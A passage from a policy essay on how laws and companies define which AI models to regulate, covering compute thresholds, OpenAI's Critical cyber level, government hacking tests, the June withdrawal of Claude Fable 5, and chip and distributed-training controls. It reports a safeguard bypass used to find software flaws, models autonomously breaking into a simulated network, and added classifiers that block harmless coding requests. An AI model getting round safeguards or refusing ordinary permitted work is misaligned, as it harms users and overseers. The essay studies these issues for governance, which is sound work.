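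Suppose a small distilled model, trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, scores almost as well as the best models and has 50,000 business users in the EU. Its scores and reach count in favor of designation, while its size and compute count against it. The annex doesn't specify how much each criterion counts, so the Commission could defend either decision, just as two ATF examiners could disagree about the same braced pistol.

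The vagueness does less harm here than it did to pistol owners, who could commit a crime by misjudging the ATF's factors. The Commission can question companies, and a designated model's extra duties begin only after the decision. Evading the rule is also difficult. A company could stop at 9,999 business customers, but that would remove only the presumption about reach.

The main weakness is that the process is slow. The Commission has to notice the model, collect evidence and justify a decision, and its evaluation unit is small. But the Commission can update the annex itself unless the European Parliament or the member states object, while the American state agencies that review compute thresholds can only recommend changes.

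### OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking

AI companies set their own capability thresholds, levels of tested ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

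Words such as "many", "hardened" and "novel" leave room for judgment, and OpenAI assumes the worst in doubtful cases. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it strengthened the model's safeguards because early results meant it could not rule out the Critical level. This is a sensible trigger because it is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. Sarah Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra became the first model OpenAI released at the Critical level.

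Reaching the level costs the company money and annoys some customers. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that try to trick a model into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that the company considers risky.

OpenAI wrote the definition, runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the policy. California's SB 53 limits this freedom a little by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The law may also encourage them to word their thresholds loosely, since loose thresholds are easier to comply with.

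### How the choice of test decides the classification

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published an outside check on the rating in December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks by three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute said the result supported the Critical rating for both Astra models.

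The network's designers had reviewed its security and left no deliberate way in, according to the abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). This made the test harder than the institute's earlier ones, but other conditions made it easier. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some access they should not have had, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result is closer to what a thief with the model's parameters could do than to what an ordinary customer could do.

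Someone could therefore object that the institute had not tested a "hardened real-world" system. That objection holds under the first part of OpenAI's definition, which requires real systems, but is weaker under the second, which requires only hardened targets. Both Astra models might also have succeeded without the setup error, though the test can't show whether they would have.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found a smaller gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The table combines the institute's result with those in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. In FrontierCyber, models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and in CyScenarioBench, they carry out an attack from start to finish.

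| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | Never succeeded | Succeeded in every completed run |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

A law that covered any model able to break into Zero Energy would cover Astra but not Sol. If it instead covered any model that had solved a hard FrontierCyber challenge, it would include both, and if it required solving an elite challenge, it would include neither. The difficulty labels are also unreliable, because both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. All such tests can understate what a model can do.

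A law would also have to specify how often a model must succeed to count as having a capability. The AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the institute's earlier simulation, a 32-step attack that it estimated would take a person 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried five times at that success rate would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The chance would probably be lower against a real company, because a failed attempt might alert the defenders.

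Tests also go out of date quickly. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks AI models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of 8 months, and newer models have since beaten the projection. At 4.7 months per doubling, the tasks become almost six times longer in a year. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer".

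A legal line based on a capability need not move as training methods improve. A model that can break into a well-defended company is dangerous whether its training took 10^26 operations or a tenth of that. The line might need to move if defenders improved.

Redesign is less of a problem for capability thresholds than for features tests, because a developer who removes the dangerous ability has achieved the law's purpose. But a developer could still use decomposition, by selling a model that stays below the threshold on its own but crosses it when used with a separate software tool. A regulator could guard against this by testing the model with the tools that customers are likely to use.

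### A classified definition

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also relies on tests of ability, but it keeps them secret. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model is covered, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order disclaims any power to require a license. An article in Just Security argued that courts would quickly have blocked a permit system without a statute behind it.

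In August the White House showed some companies the voluntary framework that the order called for. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. The state of the art also changes with every release. In a memo, the think tank Third Way counted seven frontier models and warned that the group was constantly changing. The administration has not published the framework, and Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still don't know which models it covers.

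Some secrecy is reasonable. A published test of hacking ability could show attackers what to aim for, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. The ATF gave a similar reason for refusing to say how much surface area made a brace a shoulder stock. A large developer can at least ask the government about its own model. But according to Axios, the companies that the White House did not invite to the August meetings still did not know what was in the framework.

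The framework excludes open models, a category that includes the strongest Chinese ones. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two Chinese model families in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The exclusion also means that an American developer could avoid review by letting anyone download a model, after which nobody could withdraw it. Few companies would give away their best product for this reason, but a definition that rewards releasing models in a way that is harder to control is badly drafted.

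### Two named models, withdrawn for 19 days

Ten days after the order, the government restricted two models by name. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations working on cyber defense. Then the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

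Commerce eased the controls in stages. In a letter of June 26, it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had been making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove (2026)).

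Naming the models made clear what the government had restricted, but left much doubt about why. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other public models had the same ability, whether his department had tested them all by the same standard, and what "principled distinctions" separated the restricted models from the rest. Anthropic partly answered with its own tests, in which several weaker models found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the one attack demonstration that Fable had produced.

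Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than one hundred cybersecurity leaders also said that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. If they are right, Commerce restricted one model and left others on sale that could do the same things. Commerce's defenders could answer, as the California court did to a similar complaint about listed rifles, that lawmakers may address a problem one step at a time. That is harder to argue here, because the letter gave no reason for starting with Anthropic.

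An unnamed senior White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate before it turned to export controls, according to the Atlantic Council. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases (*Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026)).

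OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a limited group on June 26 at the government's request, and Axios reported on July 8 that officials had approved a wide release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no company could treat such a request as voluntary. The conservative think tank AEI also describes "an ad hoc licensing regime". This part of the criticism is convincing, since the order disclaims licensing, yet the government was approving releases within six weeks.

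Most critics object to the method more than to the power. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the June order "standardless", and also points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself argued for a power to block dangerous models after an outside assessment.

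Commerce's letter to one company took effect the same day, faster than any of the gun rules. If Anthropic had released Fable again under another name, Commerce could have sent another letter. Makers of listed rifles could rely on renaming because legislatures took years to respond. The letter harmed customers in many countries, who lost both models for weeks, and programmers, because the new classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often.

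### Is using a model an export?

Commerce's order may have been unlawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for certain exports. One of the rules the department cited concerns military intelligence agencies in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The letter nevertheless restricted all foreign nationals, and the department did not explain in it what military use it was concerned about.

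Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A user who asks Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the model's parameters or code. The Commerce Department decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

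The department's best reply is that foreign users could distill the model, so access may gradually transfer the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this argument weak because the rules for releases inside the country exclude software in machine-readable form, which a patient engineer can also reverse-engineer. A lawsuit filed on June 23 makes a similar case against the order.

Commerce had no existing category for these models. A Biden administration rule would have added model parameters to the control list, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. Naming two products was probably the quickest substitute.

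### What counts as a copy of a model

The 1994 assault weapons ban covered "copies or duplicates" of the guns it named. A lasting rule that named AI models would need a similar phrase, but it is hard to say what the phrase would mean. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable is available to the public and has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Even counting such models is difficult. Commerce's June letter named two, which the four members of Congress called "a single AI model".

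| Pair | Same name? | Same parameters? | Same abilities without safeguards? | Same for an ordinary user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | No | Apparently | Yes | No |
| Fable 5 before and after the new classifier | Yes | Apparently | Yes | No |
| A model before and after slight further training | Up to the company | No | Nearly | Nearly |
| A strong model and a student distilled from it | No | No | Partly | Partly |

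A rule that identified models by name would miss a renamed model, and a rule that required identical parameters would miss a model that had been trained for one more day. Both would have the same flaw as the ATF's reading of "copies" as exact copies. Comparing models' abilities works better, just as comparing the parts that make a gun fire worked better in Massachusetts. But a rule that compares abilities is in effect a capability threshold, and naming a model adds little to it.

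Commerce named only the model in its letter, but it was in effect judging a combination of model, safeguards and users. It let Fable 5 return after Anthropic added a classifier, although the underlying model had apparently not changed. It also let approved organizations have Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, several days before the public got Fable 5 back.

Whether a rule should count Fable and Mythos as one model depends on the danger it addresses. A thief who copies the parameters gets the same thing from either, so a rule about security should treat them as one. A rule about misuse by customers can treat them as two, as long as Fable's safeguards hold. Anthropic reported at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior, but it thinks no model can be completely immune to such tricks.

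The law would therefore need to specify how badly safeguards must fail before the public version counts as the restricted one. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that scores a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same. The scale is another multi-factor test, written by the companies that would apply it. Still, it would have given both sides specific criteria to argue over in June.

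### Banning AI by its outcome

Instead of naming capabilities or models, some campaigners would ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. This wording describes exactly what they fear, and a company could not design around it without removing the danger. But in the 2025 online discussion of how to word such a ban, the lawyer who started the discussion pointed out that a rule defined by a final outcome can operate only after the outcome has happened, which in this case would leave nobody to enforce it.

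Campaigners can correctly answer that the word "could" lets a court act earlier, but the court would then have to estimate the chance that an unfinished model will cause extinction, and experts disagree widely about that. A developer who sincerely put the chance near zero would not know whether the law applied. Drunk-driving laws avoid the equivalent problem by setting a blood alcohol limit, so police need not predict which drivers will kill someone.

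The lawyer proposed regulating measurable precursors instead, as arms control does. Nuclear inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as roughly enough to make a bomb, and missile exporters pay special attention to rockets that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. For AI, the suggested precursors included a model's ability to copy itself without help, to acquire money or computers on a large scale, and to deceive people systematically. The lawyer offered these only as illustrations, and testing for each would raise the same problems as testing for hacking.

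The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak because physicists know how much plutonium a bomb needs, but no one knows how much of any ability an AI system would need to escape human control. Precursor rules therefore risk drawing a precise line in the wrong place. Some supporters of a ban accept this and prefer a deliberately low limit, such as a cap of eight top-end chips per owner, which they would loosen as knowledge improves. Such a limit would be easy to check, but it would also stop much harmless work.

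Another participant proposed reversing the definition, so that the ban would cover every system unless its developer had shown that it could not cause a catastrophe. American chemical law does something similar by treating every unlisted substance as new. Critics replied that the same logic would make a glass of water a nuclear weapon until someone proved otherwise. A regulator could avoid that by exempting classes of systems, such as anything no more capable than the models of a past year, but developers of new models would still have to prove that their models could not cause a catastrophe.

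A lawyer working in Tokyo defended vague wording. According to him, the Japanese tax authority punishes companies that follow the letter of the law while defeating its purpose, and it publishes answers to companies' questions so that honest companies can plan. This approach probably depends on companies trusting officials. AI companies seem unlikely to trust officials in Washington that way now, given the secrecy of the American framework and the June withdrawal.

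Proposals from late 2026 mostly combine several triggers. An article in Tech Policy Press calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk" and would treat a classified capability test the same way. Whichever screen a model triggers first, the article argues, regulators should follow it with evaluations of dangerous abilities, checks for later changes to the model, attention to how the company releases it, and incident reports. Regulators would also need authority to update the criteria. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain how companies develop and release frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

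A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment would regulate the large developers themselves, mainly so that governments can learn what the newest models do and how risky they are. Regulators would not have to decide whether Fable and Mythos are one model or two, since the same company is responsible for both.

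## AI models built or altered outside the large companies

Rules for large developers do not cover someone who downloads a finished model and changes it, or a team of ten that trains its own. Their models are the AI equivalent of home-built guns. American law leaves most people who build guns at home alone and regulates the companies that supply them, which works as long as the builders need those companies. Anyone building a capable AI model needs either a published model to start from or a large number of chips, so most proposed controls apply to those who publish models or supply chips.

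### Modified open-weight models

The most capable models that outsiders can alter are ones that companies gave away. According to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026), the Paris company Mistral published Large 4's parameters, also called weights, in late October. Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo, which it presents as an American alternative to Chinese open models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, did better than Ergo on two coding tests. The best open-weight models are now some months behind the best closed ones.

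Altering an open model costs far less than making one. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes how the startup Prime Intellect further trained QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, with the help of more than 800 machines connected over the internet. Most people who modify models do much less training. They may also weaken the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and the original developer cannot stop them.

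The legal duties fall almost entirely on the original developer. The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from most of its documentation rules, unless the model has systemic risk, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. If Large 4 took more than 10^25 operations to train, Mistral has the same duties as the developer of a closed model. Under the one-third rule, somebody who modifies a model trained with 10^25 operations has no such duties until the modification takes 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is more than the whole training run of Marin, a large open model described below. California's law covers Amazon if Ergo took more than 10^26 operations, but apparently not a customer who retrains the model.

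If open models stay only months behind closed ones, a modified open model will probably be able to do most of what closed models can do now by next year, with whatever safeguards the modifier chose to keep. The present rules are weakest here, because people running the strongest models that anyone can run without supervision have the fewest duties.

### Models trained from scratch on small budgets

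Training a new model costs more than altering one and usually gives a weaker result, but small models have improved quickly. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from autumn 2024, points out that 18 months after the original GPT-4 was released, 8-billion-parameter models matched it on key tests, although GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model can run on a good home computer.

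The teams have become smaller too. Mirendil, a Silicon Valley startup, announced in October 2026 that one researcher had built a coding model in three and a half months for less than $10 million. This covered data processing, experiments and the AI agents that wrote more than 99 percent of the code. The model has between 100 and 500 billion parameters, and Mirendil says it used only public data and no distillation. In the company's own tests, it came close to leading open models, including Kimi K3, on some measures. *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, doubts that the barrier to entry has fallen much. That is reasonable, since few individuals have $10 million and the model specializes in code.

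Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, is a better-documented case. It started training a 535-billion-parameter model in August 2026, using chips donated by the foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes it as the largest training run that the public has been able to follow live, and gives December 1 as the scheduled end of the main run. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) puts the team at ten full-time staff. 虎嗅's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) gives the run's total computation as about 2.7 × 10^24 operations on 11 Nvidia systems of 72 chips each.

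How far behind this leaves Marin depends on how fast training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow end, a run of Marin's size would match a 10^26 model from a little over three years earlier. At the fast end, the gap would be less than a year. Both figures are rough inferences, and a project may do better or worse than the average for its time.

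Marin's total training compute is 27 percent of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so only the lighter duties for general-purpose models would apply if the project offered the model in the EU. The American state laws do not cover the model.

Small developers can also use public computers. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training a model with about a trillion parameters on shared, publicly funded machines. Engineers had considered this infeasible. A government that owns the machines can set conditions for using them without passing a new law.

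### Training spread over many sites

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two practices that policy debates often confuse: a large company training one model across several of its own data centers, and many volunteers pooling their machines over the internet to train one. The first changes little for the law, since the company is known and all its compute still counts toward a threshold. Epoch AI, in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, describes a possible training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but expects companies to enlarge single data centers first.

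Volunteer networks are much smaller. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes what appears to be the largest completed run so far, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain system scored and rewarded each participant's work. There were about 20 participants, each with eight top-end Nvidia chips, according to *ImportAI 449* (Import AI, 2026).

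The table compares the volunteer projects with Marin. Marin's figure is the published one, and the others come from the Commission's formula, 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Model | Hardware | Training compute | Share of the EU's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 535B | 792 chips in 11 systems | 2.7 × 10^24 | 27% |
| Covenant-72B | About 20 participants with 8 chips each | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5% |
| Pluralis-8B | 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.3% |
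| Orion-100B (unfinished) | 48 older chips in five data centers | 7 × 10^20 | Under 0.01% |

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but it was only a test of the system. Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that his team stopped training it after about two days because of the cost, when it had processed a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. It scored slightly lower than Llama 2 on several other tests. Import AI judged that it would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but seemed dated in 2026, which puts the best volunteer-trained model two or three years behind.

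Part of the gap comes from splitting training across sites. Epoch AI cites research in which using eight sites instead of one lowered performance as much as cutting compute by a third. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports that a small model trained across three supercomputers reached a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for the same model trained in one place. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The paper describes the benefit of splitting training as "operational rather than competitive", because it lets researchers combine leftover time on several machines.

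Scale is a bigger problem than efficiency for training over the internet. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest models trained this way had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest models of all. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, against 5-fold for frontier models, so they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubted that they would, because volunteers would have to gather an enormous number of chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project in history, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is twice the EU's threshold but a fifth of the American one.

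The doubt looks justified so far. If the record had grown 20-fold a year, it would now be near 10^25 operations, and Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that. Its team then left the network, and the remaining members planned a trillion-parameter run, according to *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post by BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain services. No one appears to have completed that run. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic I*, a model from the same network, has 10 billion parameters.

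A training run on volunteers' machines raises the question of who owes the legal duties. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Pluralis-8B, in which no participant ever held the whole model and machines joined or left more than 1,200 times in 40 days. The AI Act places duties on a "provider", and California counts the compute that a "person" has used. Both terms fit Pluralis Research, the company that admitted the participants and ran the services that saved and monitored the model, much better than they fit someone who lent a graphics card for a weekend. The terms would be harder to apply if a network ever worked without an organizer. At present the question has little practical effect, because these runs are all far below the thresholds for the heavier duties.

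### Registering clusters and tracking chips

Researchers find that distributed training could let a determined developer avoid oversight that depends on spotting large data centers, so regulators would need other ways to detect such training. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on the memory and compute of clusters.

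Under a registration rule, anyone who connects enough AI chips to exceed a set limit would have to tell the government. The limit could apply to the chips' combined speed or to their memory. Memory is a useful measure because a large model has to fit in it during training, so a cluster with little memory is poorly suited to training one, however fast it is. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that favors halting frontier development, would go further and move all clusters above a set size into monitored data centers.

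Chip tracking would work like the serial number on a gun's receiver, except that the record would follow the chip past its first buyer. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider tracking feasible because so few companies make the essential parts. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory those chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-making machines. Barnett wants the next generation of chips to keep working only if they prove their location.

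Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owner. They believe many of the remaining 4.5 million are also traceable, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. If governments tracked new chips, that number would shrink as the old ones went out of date.

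Cloud companies could be required to check who their large customers are. SB 1047 would have required California data centers to do this when a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, and the Commerce Department proposed a similar federal rule in 2024. The closest requirement now in force is the November 2026 export rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies. Each cloud company sees only the work on its own machines, so the checks would be much more useful if all the companies reported to one regulator.

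A duty on publishers would require a developer to remove a model's safeguards, as a hostile user might, and test it in that form before releasing its weights. California's pre-release report and the EU's systemic-risk evaluations already apply to open models above their thresholds, but neither law has a separate rule for open release. Koopmanschap and Barten's list of controls from eight international proposals has no category for publishing weights either. The omission is odd because the next developer can build on a published model without using the compute that the other controls are meant to limit.

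Whistleblower protection appears in five of the eight proposals. California's SB 53 already protects employees who work on safety at frontier developers and report catastrophic dangers, but it doesn't cover smaller teams. Such protection also helps only if a project includes someone who might report it, and Mirendil's had one researcher. A project with hundreds of staff is hard to keep secret.

### The limits in the international proposals

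Four of the eight proposals give numbers. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a worldwide system for pausing AI development. Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would ban the largest runs and license smaller ones. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, with cluster speeds converted into approximate numbers of Nvidia H100 chips.

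| | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| Further training of a finished model banned above | – | 10^23 | – | – |
| Training licensed or monitored above | – | 10^22 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Clusters banned above | – | – | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
| Clusters licensed or monitored above | – | 16 H100s | 100 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

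The proposed thresholds for a ban differ by a factor of 1,000. Scher and colleagues would have forbidden Marin's run and monitored Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B. The other three proposals would have banned none of them, and their training limits would not have required a license for any of them. But Marin's 792 chips are about as fast as 2,000 H100s, so the project would have needed a license under the cluster limits proposed by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues. Covenant-72B would have needed one under Miotti and colleagues' limit only if regulators had counted its participants' machines as a single cluster. Only Scher and colleagues set a numerical limit for further training, which would close most of the gap left by the EU's one-third rule. Miotti and colleagues would instead require a license for any modification that increases a model's capabilities. That definition is closer to what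 makes a model dangerous, but applying it would require testing the model.

A limit on cluster size makes a limit on training compute easier to enforce. Sixteen H100s running continuously at full speed would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, so unregistered clusters of that size matter little individually. A hundred H100s would need about three years to reach 10^25, the level at which Miotti and colleagues would require a license.

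But low limits are harder to police. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could find most sites with 10,000 or more H100s if nobody tried to hide them, and that detection gets much worse below that size. Their figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. Still, enforcing a limit of 16 chips would depend almost entirely on tracking chips from the factory. The limit would also have to exempt ordinary graphics cards, as Koopmanschap and Barten do, although most of the machines that trained Pluralis-8B used such cards.

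### Objections to the controls

Some of these measures would affect people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for traffic that indicates distributed training, which would require examining everyone's traffic to find a handful of projects. The political scientist Milton Mueller, whom Ansari cites as the strongest skeptic, argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require controlling distributed computing in general. Supporters can reply that registration and tracking cover specialized chips, most of which are already in data centers, and not home computers. Cryptographic methods may eventually let an inspector confirm what a chip ran without seeing the data. The reply is convincing for registration but not for traffic monitoring, which Barnett says a competent adversary might defeat.

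Pooled training may also protect privacy. Kryś and colleagues note that it could make it possible to use data that owners will not hand over. Hospitals, for example, might train a model together without sharing their patients' records.

Researchers have more to lose from these restrictions than most people. Barnett's full plan would restrict work that raises AI's general abilities or improves distributed training, and governments might interview scientists to check compliance. The restriction would presumably cover the methods behind Covenant-72B and the attempt to combine three supercomputers. Hyperdimensional observed in 2024 that most universities had at best a few hundred AI chips for the whole faculty, and that sharing chips between universities would give academics access to far more. A limit of 16 chips would put nearly every such university under monitoring, whereas Aguirre's limit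 of 1,000 would affect few.

Barnett answers that the research restrictions would begin only if governments decided further development was too dangerous. For now, he mostly recommends tracking chips, collecting information from developers and keeping the chip industry concentrated. That makes the proposal easier to accept today, but it doesn't address a scientist's concern that governments would use the power too readily once they had it.

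Small developers worry about cost and dependence. Barnett would limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer them toward cloud services. Startups would then rent from a few very large companies, some of which they compete with. Kryś and colleagues list protection against concentrated power as a benefit of decentralized AI. Most small teams already rent their chips, since an older one costs about $1.25 an hour according to Cruz, so the change would be smaller than it sounds. Registering a cluster need not cost much either. Requiring a license before each training run would be a much heavier burden, because a delay of a few months can put a startup out of business.

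Hyperdimensional warns more broadly that governments could repeat the war on drugs, with controls pushing AI development out of sight. That risk would be serious for a ban with a very low limit, but it is smaller for registration, because a legitimate developer gives up little by registering. Marin, for example, published its plans, code and results as it went, though no law required it.

The remaining dispute is about publishing models, which nobody can undo. Barnett notes that the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary hard drive, and that a model trained on 10,000 or more chips can run on a few. The website Pirate Face offers copies of open models through file-sharing links that it says "can never be taken down". Supporters of duties on publishers conclude that any government action has to come before release.

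Opponents reply that a duty in one country achieves little when the best open models come from another, and that once any developer publishes a dangerous model, everyone has it. No single country can prevent the spread of an ability, but delaying it by several months can still be useful, for example to allow time to repair software flaws that the model could find. The duty would also fall on very few companies, since hardly anyone can afford to train a model near the frontier.

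Permanence also benefits users. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, its customers lost the model for 19 days, but no government could cut off people who had downloaded Kimi. This is an advantage for a business that relies on a harmless model. If the model is dangerous, however, the tests before release are the last chance to prevent the harm.
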